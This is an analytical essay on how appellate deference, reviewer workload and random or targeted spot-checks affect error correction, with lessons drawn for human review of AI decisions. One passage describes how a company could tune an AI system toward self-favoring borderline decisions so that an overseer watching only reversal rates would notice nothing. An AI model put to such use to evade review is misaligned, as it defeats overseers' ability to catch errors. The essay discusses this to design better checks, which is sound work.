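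Unlike courts, overseers of AI can measure r. They can run the system on several hundred cases with known answers and count how often it makes a given finding when the finding is true and when it is false. If the figures are 90% and 10%, r is 9, and a reviewer should overturn the finding only when more than 90% sure that it is wrong. That holds only if the system and the reviewer tend to make mistakes on different cases. If both rely on the same misleading document, the system's finding adds little to what the reviewer already believed, and the right value of r is closer to 1.

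A good result on such a test would justify giving some weight to a system that can't explain its decisions. The majority in *Salve Regina* would give none to a judge's "feel" for state law, which is untested. But the result wouldn't tell a claimant why the system refused them or what to argue on appeal.

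## Whether the courts' levels of review change results

Standards of review, whether for court cases or AI decisions, are worth having only if reviewers behave differently under them. An agency could tell its caseworkers to accept one class of AI decisions unless clearly wrong and to decide another class from scratch, and the caseworkers might skim both. Legal scholars have looked for a difference in US courts for decades, mostly by counting how often federal agencies win when challenged. Their counts disagree, largely because they collected cases in different ways.

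### Counting wins

US judges have at least six tests for reviewing agencies, depending on what the agency did. In the broadest of the older counts, *Reasonable Agencies* (2010), the law professor David Zaring argued that the choice of test hardly affects the result. In Zaring's own sample of 226 cases, which covered two of the tests, judges upheld about 70% of agency actions. Zaring then pooled eleven studies, with 5,081 cases in all, and agencies won 69% of the time. A follow-up article, *Rule by Reasonableness* (2011), gives the standard deviation among the studies as about 7.5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them should fall between 61% and 77%. Zaring concluded that judges already ask only whether the agency acted reasonably, and that the law should drop the other tests.

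Richard Pierce reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He found its argument compelling at first, but later decided that "reasonable" means nothing until someone lists what makes an agency's action reasonable, and that the list would bring back most of the complexity.

If the eleven studies were all the same size, with about 460 cases each, chance alone would give their results a standard deviation of about 2 points. The actual standard deviation is more than three times that, so the studies probably differ in some real way. The standard of review, the agency, the court or the decade might explain the difference, and averaging can't separate these. Zaring averaged the studies because one unreliable study matters less in a pool of eleven, but averaging doesn't correct a limitation they all share, which is that they count only disputes that reached a court.

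### The Chevron gap

For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine was an exception to the rule that appeals courts decide legal questions de novo. It came from a 1984 Supreme Court case about whether a "source" of air pollution could mean a whole factory or only each piece of equipment inside it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had chosen the whole factory, and the Court upheld that reading. It told judges to review an agency's reading of a statute it administers in two steps. At step one, the judge asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question and, if so, applied Congress's answer. If the statute was ambiguous, the judge moved to step two and accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if another reading was better.

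For *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), Barnett and Walker collected the published appeals-court opinions from 2003 to 2013 that referred to *Chevron*, and recorded the outcome for 1,558 agency interpretations. Agencies won 77.4% of the time when the court applied *Chevron* and 53.6% when it didn't. The second group includes cases under the weaker *Skidmore* standard, where the weight a court gives an agency's view depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. For comparison, they cite an earlier study of the Supreme Court by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer.

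| Standard the court applied | Agency wins, appeals courts, 2003–2013 | Agency wins, Supreme Court, 1984–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| *Skidmore* | 56.0% | 73.5% |
| De novo | 38.5% | 66.0% |

Across all the standards, agencies won 71% of the time in the appeals courts, very close to Zaring's pooled figure. An average win rate of about 70% can therefore occur even when there is a gap of nearly 24 points between cases with *Chevron* deference and cases without it.

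It is harder to say whether deference caused the gap, because judges had some choice about when to apply *Chevron*. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) gives an extreme example. If judges cited *Chevron* only when they already intended to uphold the agency, agencies would win 100% of *Chevron* cases even though the doctrine had not changed any result.

Some of Barnett and Walker's results are somewhat consistent with this. When judges stopped at step one because they found the statute clear, agencies won 39.0% of the time, almost the same as under de novo review. When judges went on to step two, agencies won 93.8% of the time. Judges can often find a statute clear if they dislike the agency's reading, or ambiguous if they accept it. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for four states around the Great Lakes and Tennessee Valley, applied *Chevron* to only 61% of interpretations, compared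 with 89% in the D.C. Circuit. But when it did, agencies won 88% of the time, the highest rate in the country. We can't tell from these figures whether its judges saved *Chevron* for cases the agency was going to win anyway or took deference more seriously than other judges.

The same ambiguity would affect AI review if caseworkers could choose the tier after reading the file. A caseworker who agreed with the AI would call the case routine, and one who disagreed would call it difficult. Reversal rates would then differ sharply between tiers even if the tiers did not influence any decisions.

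Stiglitz tried to get around the problem by selecting cases regardless of which doctrine the judges cited. A language model searched about 491,000 published federal decisions going back to 1875 and picked out roughly 28,000 in which a court had reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. Other models then classified each one as a win or a loss for the agency, using hundreds of cases that four law students had read and labelled. This classification scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it mislabelled a fair number of cases.

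Deference to agencies expanded twice in this period, first after 1937, as President Roosevelt's appointees filled the courts, and again with *Chevron*. Agencies won about 60% of their cases in the appeals courts before and after both changes. Stiglitz also compared the same judges' decisions before and after each change, using periods from five to forty years on either side, and mostly found effects close to zero. For *Chevron*, all but one of the appeals-court estimates ruled out an effect as large as 5 percentage points, which is about how much an agency's chance of winning would change if its case moved to a random other circuit.

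In an older study that Stiglitz cites, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that appeals courts affirmed agencies 61% of the time in 1975 and 81% in 1985, the year after *Chevron*. The increase is limited evidence that *Chevron* changed results, because the rate had already reached 76% in 1984 and was back at 76% in 1988.

The 60% figure is also well below the 71% that Barnett and Walker found among opinions citing *Chevron*. The periods differ and the models make mistakes, but selective citation would produce a difference in this direction. Barnett and Walker's gap probably overstates the effect of deference.

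### How a win rate can stay flat when the standard matters

A flat win rate is still weak evidence that standards have no effect, because the people involved know the standard and adjust to it. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein made this argument about lawsuits in general.

Suppose trial judges make 1,000 rulings, and an appeals panel that read all of them would have doubts spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Under de novo review, the panel reverses whenever its doubt is above 50%. Lawyers can predict this fairly well, so the losing side doesn't appeal a ruling that looks safe, and the winning side settles when reversal looks likely. Only the 200 rulings with doubts between 40% and 60% go to appeal, and the panel reverses half of them.

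Now suppose the standard becomes more deferential and the line moves to 75%. The lawyers adjust, so the 200 rulings between 65% and 85% go to appeal, and the panel again reverses half, leaving the reversal rate unchanged. But 250 losing parties, whose rulings have doubts between 50% and 75%, no longer get the reversal or settlement they would have had before.

Real litigants don't sort themselves this neatly. If they did, about half of appeals would succeed, and far fewer do. But even partial sorting hides some of a standard's effect.

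Stiglitz thinks sorting matters less in disputes over agency rules. Agencies issue only about 75 major rules a year. Many of these cost an industry over $100 million annually, so somebody will usually sue even with poor odds, and agencies rarely settle by withdrawing a rule. A former head of the EPA reported in the 1980s that 80% of its rules from the previous decade had been litigated, though other researchers have suggested a lower rate. The result depends heavily on how many disputes stay out of court. If 25% did before 1937 and 40% did afterwards, the true effect of the 1937 change could range from a 14-point fall in the agencies' win rate to an 11-point rise.

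Agencies can adjust too, by writing bolder rules when they expect deference. Stiglitz offers a simple model. Let x be the boldness of a rule, from 0 to 1. Each judge upholds rules up to a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a rule of boldness x survives with probability 1 − x. The agency gains x if it wins and nothing if it loses. Its expected gain is therefore x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5, where it wins half its cases.

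Deference raises every judge's limit by some amount δ. The chance of winning becomes 1 + δ − x, and the agency's best choice of boldness becomes x = (1 + δ)/2. If δ = 0.2, an agency that kept writing rules of boldness 0.5 would win 70% of the time. Instead it chooses 0.6 and wins 60% of the time, so its win rate rises half as much as it would have if the rules had stayed the same.

Stiglitz shows that agencies in this kind of model typically keep part of the benefit of greater deference as extra wins, so the win rate should still rise a little. Agencies with a strong sense of mission should use more of the benefit to write bolder rules, so their win rates should rise less. The data show no obvious pattern of that kind, and the effects are small even in the first five years after each change, when agencies had had less time to adapt. Stiglitz takes this as a sign that the doctrines did very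 little, but admits that nobody can measure how bold the rules were.

A company that runs an AI system could adapt in the same way. If it learned that reviewers would overturn only clear errors, it could set the system to decide more borderline cases in the company's favor, until the reversal rate rose back to its old level. An overseer watching only that rate would think nothing had changed. A random floor judged by a fixed standard would be much more likely to catch the change.

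### After Chevron

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, even when it is ambiguous. An agency's expertise may still persuade them, but they can no longer accept its reading just because it is permissible.

*Loper Bright* reduced deference less than it might seem. When the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate", judges check only that the agency stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. Past decisions that relied on *Chevron* also remain in force. And *Loper Bright* concerns questions of law, so the Court could still require deference in *Urias-Orellana*, the asylum case.

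The most detailed count so far comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favors stronger regulation. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) identifies 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months that engaged with the new approach.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron*-era decision had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
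| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous term | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Goodwin and Holm describe this as a significant decrease from win rates above 70% under *Chevron*. The size of the decrease depends on the baseline. Barnett and Walker's 77% is too high for this purpose because it covers only cases in which judges chose to apply *Chevron*. Their 71%, for all cases that cited the doctrine, is a fairer comparison and gives a fall of 14 points, to 57%. With only 91 cases, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. But agencies' current win rate is close to Stiglitz's 58% average for the appeals courts since 1875.

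The table also has the same pattern as *Chevron*'s two steps. Agencies nearly always win when judges find that the statute gives them discretion, and usually lose when judges call the statute unambiguous. Goodwin and Holm think judges could have read several of the disputed terms as granting discretion but didn't. So judges still have some freedom to choose the label that suits the result. *Skidmore* made little difference. Agencies won 8 of the 15 cases in which judges used it, about the same share as in all 49.

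New regulations did far worse in an earlier count by Craig (2025) in the *Minnesota Law Review*. After *Loper Bright*, lower courts had struck them down almost 84% of the time, but treated agencies' other actions, especially orders in individual cases, quite differently. Craig adds that many of those regulations would have been vulnerable anyway.

Government lawyers have been less concerned. Lindsay Clayton, who works on tax litigation at the Justice Department, called agency win rates "pretty consistent", according to Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports that a department attorney said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, a description that would also fit a win rate of 57%.

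People who disagree about whether the decision was good can still agree on how far the rate fell. In *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), Ryan Mulvey of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which welcomed the end of *Chevron*, accepts that it fell from about 70% to 57%. Mulvey argues that *Chevron* had encouraged agencies to exceed their authority, a disapproving description of Stiglitz's bolder-rules effect, and that judges are now correcting this.

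If agencies do adapt, the early numbers will be misleading, because many of the rules that courts reviewed in those 14 months must date from before the decision, when agencies still expected deference. In the model, if an agency wrote rules of boldness 0.6 and then lost its deference, its win rate would fall from 60% to 40%. Once it went back to writing rules of boldness 0.5, the rate would recover to 50%. So a rise in win rates over the next few years won't show that the standard made no difference, since agencies may just have become more careful.

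The presidency also changed hands during the period counted, and new administrations often reverse their predecessors' positions. Barnett and Walker found that agencies won about 60% of the time when they contradicted their own earlier reading, compared with 82% for long-standing readings. A run of policy reversals could therefore lower the win rate under any standard.

### Watching the judges under review

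*Do Standards of Review Matter?* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2011) avoids several of these problems by studying how the people under review behave, instead of counting wins and losses in the cases reviewers get.

One study looked at federal criminal sentences. Since 1987, the Sentencing Guidelines have given trial judges a range for each combination of offense and criminal record. A judge who thinks the range is wrong for a defendant can depart from it, and the losing side can appeal. The Supreme Court made appellate review of departures deferential in 1996, Congress switched it to de novo review (without deference) in 2003, and the Court undid that change in 2005.

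If strict review restrains trial judges, their own preferences should matter less under strict review than under deferential review. Fischman and Schanzenbach tested this, using the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough measure of the judge's preferences. Democratic appointees were more lenient than Republican appointees overall, and the difference grew significantly when review was deferential. They concluded that the prospect of reversal constrains trial judges.

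This says more than a reversal rate because the comparison removes many other explanations. Suppose that under de novo review Republican appointees impose 60 months on average and Democratic appointees 57. The standard then becomes deferential, and in the same year prosecutors happen to bring less serious cases. The averages fall to 54 and 47 months. The lighter cases should lower both averages, since most federal courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. They don't easily explain why the difference grew from 3 months to 7. (These numbers are invented.)

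Data on sentences also cover cases that nobody appealed, which matters because strict review may have most of its effect before any appeal. A judge who expects a panel to overturn an unusual sentence may never impose it. If strict review deterred every sentence that a panel would overturn, there would be no reversals, and someone looking only at the reversal rate might conclude that review had no effect.

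Comparisons between the periods before and after the 2005 decision are hard to interpret because the decision also made the Guidelines advisory, which would probably widen the gap between judges whatever the standard of review. Smaller differences between judges also don't necessarily mean better sentences, since judges could all agree on sentences that are too harsh.

Judges appointed before the Guidelines existed didn't fit the pattern. They departed from the Guidelines more often and gave shorter sentences than later appointees, and the standard of review made no significant difference to the size of these gaps. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review constrains judges more when the judges respect the rules that reviewers enforce.

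A trial judge usually dislikes being reversed and can sentence differently next time, but an AI system by default repeats its errors until someone changes it. If much of the benefit of strict review comes from deterrence, an agency that copies the courts' standards without using reversals to correct the system will get only the benefit of correcting individual cases.

### What a flood of cases did

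Reviewers can also become more deferential without any change in the standard. Judges had suspected for decades that heavy caseloads caused this. The evidence was poor, because caseloads usually grow along with some new kind of case, and the new cases may just be weaker. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) studies an episode that avoids this problem.

In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Justice Department's Board of Immigration Appeals. The next month, the board expanded a fast procedure to cover most of its cases, letting a single member uphold a deportation without giving reasons. The board's output doubled, and a larger share of the people who lost went on to the federal appeals courts. About three-quarters of those who did had their first hearings in the areas covered by the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and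 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Total caseloads in those two courts rose by more than 40%, but Congress added no judgeships.

Huang studied civil appeals from trial courts, including disputes over contracts, injuries, copyright and discrimination, and left out the immigration cases. Immigration appeals go straight from the board to the appeals courts, so they couldn't have changed the civil cases by crowding the trial courts. But both kinds of case took up the time of the same appeals judges and staff. Huang used the nine other numbered circuits, which received far fewer immigration cases, as the comparison group.

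Three years into the surge, the reversal rate in civil appeals was about 4 percentage points lower in each of the two flooded circuits than Huang's model predicts it would have been without the surge. Reversals here include any decision that undid at least part of the trial court's ruling. From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit had reversed about 10% of these rulings and the Ninth about 13%, so reversals fell by between 30% and 40%. The wording of the standards hadn't changed in any way that would explain the drop.

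The result remains when Huang removes cases that might distort it. Without the appeals in which a party had no lawyer, the fall is about 5 points in both circuits. Huang also leaves out cases involving the federal government, because the surge had kept many of its lawyers busy too. The fall is then between 6 and 7 points in the Second Circuit and about 4 in the Ninth.

An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit is a useful check. Between 1996 and 1998, judges left and the Senate stalled on replacing them, until five of the court's thirteen seats were empty and the chief judge declared an emergency. Reversals fell sharply, then recovered quickly after four new judges arrived in the second half of 1998. Most of the judges who left were Republican appointees and all four new ones were Democratic appointees, so both changes moved the court in the same political direction. Politics is therefore an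 unlikely explanation for why reversals fell and then rose. In the neighboring Third Circuit, which has a similar number of judges and also includes a large city, reversals stayed roughly level through both episodes.

The evidence isn't conclusive, partly because the surge in cases affected only two of the eleven circuits, and the usual statistical methods tend to understate the uncertainty in such cases. Huang found no other circuit with the same pattern, which gives the result some support. Those two courts may also have decided easy cases first and put off hard ones, in which case some of the missing reversals were only delayed. Huang lists this as one possible mechanism, along with greater reliance on staff and less oral argument, and warns against assuming that another court with the same increase in cases would show the same fall.

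The number of civil appeals showed no abrupt change, so litigants apparently didn't adjust. They may not have known about the change in review, since a lawyer deciding in 2005 whether to appeal would have found very few recent decisions on the same issue. Litigants can respond much more easily to a new standard that the Supreme Court announces than to an unannounced drop in the time judges have. That may be why Huang found a clear effect in reversal rates and Stiglitz, who looked at announced changes, didn't. Or workload may matter more than doctrine, as Stiglitz suspects. Stiglitz proposes testing this with two sudden increases in the appeals courts' capacity: the first law clerks in 1930, and a roughly 35% increase in judgeships in 1978.

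The Supreme Court would also have had trouble noticing, because it looks for circuits that state different rules. The flooded circuits could keep stating the same rules as the other circuits while applying them less strictly. Huang calls such differences "silent splits".

The same thing could happen in an office that gives its reviewers of AI decisions a new stream of files. If their reversal rate on the old stream then falls, the office could slip in cases whose correct answers it knows and see whether the reviewers still catch the errors. This directly measures d, the reviewer's chance of fixing a wrong decision.

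Lighter scrutiny may be sensible when appeals judges are rushed, because they lose part of their advantage over trial judges. Huang points out that forcing an overloaded court to review as strictly as before could introduce errors. But judges may instead be upholding rulings because it is less work, since a reversal usually requires a carefully researched opinion. Judge Ruggero Aldisert warned of this in 1997. Huang's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

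In AI review, the risk that reviewers will add errors depends on how they respond to pressure. If they start accepting whatever the AI decided, d falls and they miss more errors. If they keep deciding every case afresh in half the time, f, the chance of a false override, probably rises as well. An office that doubles its reviewers' workload could therefore end up with more wrong decisions by telling them to keep deciding de novo than by telling them to overturn only clear mistakes.

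## Random spot-checks of veterans' benefit decisions, and targeted checks elsewhere

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which denied Joshua Bufkin's claim, has run something close to uniform spot-checking since 1998. Full-time staff attorneys read a random sample of the judges' draft decisions. When they find a legal error, they write a memo to the judge, who can correct the draft before it goes out. In its early years, the program's stated goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of cases the Veterans Court sends back.

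In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether the checks worked. One of the four researchers, David Ames, used to run the quality review office. While there, he came to suspect that its work "was not benefiting veterans", according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

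The attorneys read a random 5–10% of drafts, so those drafts should have been about as difficult, and as well written, as the rest. If the checks fixed errors, veterans should have appealed fewer of the checked decisions, and the court should have remanded fewer of them (sent them back for a new decision). Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and they describe their estimates as precise. Their comparison includes the decisions that nobody challenged, so litigants' choices about what to appeal can't distort it the way they can distort counts of agency wins in court.

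### What counted as an error

For more than a decade, the Board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. It reported 94% for 2018, when its output rose by 62%. Over the same period, the Veterans Court sent back most of the decisions that reached it. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), congressional testimony by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reports that the court sent back about 80% in recent years.

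The high remand rate among appealed decisions doesn't by itself prove that the Board's accuracy figure is wrong. The Board told GAO that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appeal 8% and the court sends back 80% of those, about 6.4% of all decisions come back. That would fit an accuracy rate of about 94% if every unappealed decision were correct. Some are probably wrong, though, since some veterans who lose presumably give up.

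Better evidence comes from decisions that both the attorneys and the court examined. In these decisions, Ho and Marcus report in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, the attorneys found defective explanations one-sixth as often as the court did. The court reversed or remanded about three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free.

The procedure that GAO described in 2023 helps explain this gap. An attorney uses checklists to look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable", because the attorneys are supposed to respect the judges' discretion. The attorney then takes any suspected error to a team meeting, and the judge gets a memo only if most of the attorneys and their chief agree that the error meets the definition. The judge can follow the memo, ignore it or ask for reconsideration, and makes the final decision even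 if the Board's chief counsel upholds the finding of error. At the time of GAO's review, nobody was tracking whether judges had corrected their drafts.

This is more deferential than clear-error review, because the attorneys can't overturn anything themselves. It also fits poorly with the court's review, because about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand are that the Board didn't adequately explain its findings, and lawyers can nearly always debate whether an explanation is adequate.

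The Board argues that remands are a poor measure of its work. Most of them follow a joint request from the veteran's representative and the VA's lawyers, which a court clerk grants without a judge examining the case. The court reverses the Board outright in only one or two dozen of the 7,000 to 9,000 appeals filed each year. The argument has some merit, because a case sent back for a better explanation may end in the same denial. But court officials told GAO that in a joint request the VA generally acknowledges a factual or legal error, or a need for more information. Outright reversals are rare partly because the court has to find clear error. Reducing remands was also one of the program's goals, although by 2023 Board officials were telling GAO that it wasn't.

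The Board once used a stricter definition. In 2002, GAO told the Board that it was understating its accuracy by counting format errors, which would never lead the court to reverse or remand. Without them, the 2001 rate would have been 92% instead of 87%. The advice was reasonable, but following it could raise the rate by five points without any improvement in the decisions.

The Board also had a reason to prefer a narrow definition, because every error its attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate it reported to Congress and the public. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the program's failure was "likely by design", because reporting high accuracy conflicted with correcting errors. The same researchers argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) that the Board used the program to placate Congress. A company that publishes how often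 its own reviewers approve its AI's decisions would have much the same incentive.

### Too few cases, too lenient a standard, or no learning

Random checks could fail because they cover too few cases, because the reviewers apply too lenient a standard, or because the people under review don't learn from the corrections. The evidence best supports the second explanation.

Spot-checking 5% of decisions cannot directly fix more than about 5% of the errors, however good the reviewers are. But Ho and colleagues compared checked decisions with unchecked ones, so low coverage can't explain why the checked ones were no better. Extending the same review to every draft would have applied an ineffective check to everyone, at up to twenty times the cost.

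A rough calculation suggests that the standard alone could have produced this result. At 94% accuracy, the attorneys flag 6 of every 100 drafts they read. Suppose veterans appeal 8% of decisions, whether or not the attorneys flagged them, and the court sends back 80% of those appeals. Then about one draft in 200 is both flagged and later appealed. If judges perfectly corrected every flagged draft, the share of checked decisions that come back from the court would fall from 6.4% to about 6.0%. In a 5% sample of 600,000 cases, or 30,000 cases, the standard error of this share is about 0.14 points, so even that fall would be only just detectable. If the attorneys had flagged six times as many drafts, the fall would have been about 2.3 points, which the study would almost certainly have detected.

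These numbers are only illustrative, because the 8% is a recent figure and veterans may be more likely to appeal flagged decisions. The chance (d) that a review would fix an error was very low, and it would have stayed low no matter how the Board chose its cases.

The study provides little evidence about learning. If a memo taught a judge to write better decisions in general, the judge's unchecked decisions would improve too, and the comparison between checked and unchecked decisions would not show that improvement. It would not show deterrence either, because judges who knew that any draft might be sampled had a reason to take care with all of them.

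Still, the checks gave each judge little to learn from. About 90 judges signed 50,000 decisions a year, or roughly 560 each. A 5% check would cover 28 of a judge's decisions and, at a 6% error rate, produce fewer than two memos a year. The sample may have been too small for this purpose. GAO also found that three of the four most common types of error stayed the same from 2020 to 2022 in cases under the Board's newer appeals process, and that the Board hadn't systematically analyzed why.

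The Social Security Administration, which decides far more disability claims, gives its judges more feedback. It has used "heat maps" of errors to see whether a mistake is particular to one judge or common to many. Judges can look up why their past decisions were sent back and take training on those problems. Software also flags more than 30 types of possible error in a draft before the judge issues the decision, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*.

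### What the auditors found, and what changed

GAO's audit also found problems with the accuracy figure. One official calculated it and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined, so GAO couldn't verify those years' rates.

The sampling method was sound. By 2023 the attorneys were reading about 300 drafts a month, enough to estimate monthly accuracy for each of the two kinds of appeal to within about five percentage points. In fiscal year 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer process, or 8.1%. GAO estimated from this that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's decisions under the process contained an error, though judges may have corrected some errors before the decisions went out.

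That range accounts only for chance in which decisions were sampled. To get the real error rate, the Board would have to divide 8.1% by the share of errors that its attorneys catch. If they caught one in six errors of every kind, the real rate would be nearly 50%. Nobody knows whether it is that high, because the one-in-six figure covers only defective explanations in decisions that veterans chose to appeal.

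GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals* describes, in status notes, some changes the Board has since made. More than one official now helps calculate the accuracy rate. Judges must say in writing whether they accept each memo, and between October 2023 and April 2024 they rejected 0.35% of the feedback. If they revised their drafts to match those answers, the main obstacle now isn't judges defying the memos. The Board is also preparing monthly reports that will show judges which of their decisions the court sent back. These reports could teach judges more than the memos do, because they use the court's standard. None of these changes alters what the attorneys count as an error, and GAO lists all four of its recommendations as open.

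### Checking the awards most likely to be wrong

State agencies make the initial decisions on federal disability claims. The law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the adult awards before payments begin, a step called pre-effectuation review. According to the administration's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews*, a predictive model identifies the awards most likely to be wrong, and the administration reviews a random sample of those. Separate quality reviews measure each state's accuracy.

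The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results for fiscal year 2024. Reviewers examined 354,496 awards, 51.3% of the total, and returned 14,616 to the states for correction. The agency expects 5,707 of these to become denials. It also reviewed a few thousand decisions to continue existing benefits.

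After all appeals, it expects about 3,200 denials or terminations to stand, saving the federal government $919 million over the recipients' lifetimes. The reviews cost about $60 million, or roughly $170 each, and the resulting appeals bring the total to $74 million. The savings were about 12 times the cost, the same ratio as in the Social Security Administration's figures for 2023.

Those figures also suggest that the reviews do some damage. About 45% of the people who lose an award this way are expected to get it back on appeal. Some will have brought new evidence or become sicker in the meantime, so not all of these cases were false overrides, but everyone had to wait for the money. The agency's savings also include benefits withheld from people who were wrongly denied and gave up, which would count as a loss in a full accounting.

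Denials get much less attention. The agency may use a similar model to select denials for review, but the law doesn't require this, and any mistakes found don't count against a state's accuracy score. One justification is that a person who is wrongly denied can appeal, whereas nobody appeals a wrong award. Still, checking awards closely while leaving checks of denials optional will tend to push decisions towards denial.

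It is unclear how much the predictive model contributes, because the annual reports don't compare it with random selection. Reviewing 51.3% of awards at random would find about 51.3% of the errors that reviewers can detect, and perfect targeting would find all of them. So at this level of coverage, the model can at most roughly double the yield of random selection.

The legal minimum may also force some reviews to be done where they save less money. Reviews under the insurance program for people with a work history saved about $14 for every dollar spent, while reviews of Supplemental Security Income, for people with very little money, saved about $3. Both programs have the same 50% minimum. Moving some reviews from Supplemental Security Income to the insurance program might save more, although average savings can't establish how much an additional review would save.

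### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

A study of workplace inspections comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. Each year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, one OSHA program ranked workplaces in hazardous industries by their injury rates from two years earlier. It put about 3,500 with the highest rates on a primary list and roughly the next 7,000 on a secondary list. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones the office would inspect.

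Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to measure the effect of inspections and found that each one led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a Conversable Economist blog post about the study, quotes their estimate that an inspection yields about $125,000 in social benefits, roughly 35 times its cost to OSHA.

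The effect may be smaller. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a 4% reduction in injuries, or 0.8 fewer per inspection over four years. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is conservative because it doesn't adjust for the 24% of unselected workplaces that were inspected within the next three years. If this estimate is right, and each injury avoided is worth the same as before, an inspection brings about $42,000 in benefits and costs about $3,400, which is still a ratio of 12 to 1.

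The lottery also let the researchers estimate what other selection rules would have achieved with the same number of inspections. They used it to work out how much an inspection helps different kinds of workplaces, then added up those effects for the workplaces each rule would have chosen.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's program |
|---|---|
| Most injuries in past years | 1.9 times as many |
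| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

Three-quarters of the improvement from the best rule was therefore possible without machine learning. Conversable Economist explains that injury rates fluctuate from year to year, so a workplace with one bad year may have fixed its problem before the inspector arrives. Averaging over four years identifies persistently dangerous workplaces. Ranking by number of injuries may also favor large workplaces, where one visit can protect more people.

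Choosing workplaces by predicted benefit did only slightly better than choosing them by predicted injuries. The two methods could in principle differ a lot, as they did in the test by Park and colleagues, where many of the most suspicious answers were impossible to repair. In OSHA's case, inspectors seem to have been able to help most of the dangerous workplaces.

Nobody has tried these rules in practice. Johnson and colleagues found that models trained only on the 2001–2006 lists brought similar benefits on the 2007–2010 lists, so the gains don't depend on information from the future. But employers who could predict inspections might behave differently, for instance by taking less care if they knew they wouldn't be inspected. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers also acknowledge concerns about fairness and about rules that nobody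 can explain. Conversable Economist suggests keeping some randomness so that every employer has a reason to be careful. Another reason to keep it is that OSHA's lottery made it possible to measure the benefit of an inspection at all.

### How far the programs are comparable

| Program | Selection | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' appeals | Random 5–10% of drafts | No appreciable effect on appeals or remands | A team of full-time attorneys |
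| Disability awards | Random sample of the awards most likely to be wrong, covering 51% of all awards | About 5,700 awards changed to denials, with about 3,200 changes expected to last | $74 million a year, including appeals |
| Workplace inspections, actual | Random within lists of high-injury workplaces | 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection (0.8 in the analysis planned in advance) | About $3,400 per inspection |
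| Workplace inspections, simulated | Highest past injuries, predicted injuries or predicted benefit | 1.9 to 2.2 times as many injuries averted | Same number of inspections |

The veterans' and disability programs differ in too many ways besides how they choose cases for this table to show that random checks fail and targeted checks work. Social Security's reviewers can send a decision back and require a correction, while the Board's attorneys can only advise. Social Security also checks about half of its awards, and it looks only for awards that should have been denials or lack support.

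The two programs have also been evaluated differently. Ho and colleagues compared the Board's checked decisions with similar unchecked ones, using an independent court's response as the outcome. Only that comparison shows that the Board's checks achieved very little. Social Security counts the corrections that its own reviewers prompted. A similar count would make the Board's program look better than Social Security's, because the Board's attorneys found errors in 8.1% of the drafts in the 2022 sample, while Social Security returned 4.1% of awards. Social Security's reviews probably do more, since they change thousands of decisions, but its figures can't show how many of those changes were right.

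The inspection study is the only one of the three that varies the selection rule while holding everything else constant. It supports targeting, with a gain of about two to one over a program that was already targeted. Workplaces on OSHA's primary list had more than five times the average injury rate, so the gain over inspecting workplaces completely at random would probably be larger. But those inspections were already preventing injuries. Better selection multiplies the effect of each check, so it would have added little to the checks by the Board's attorneys, which had almost no effect.

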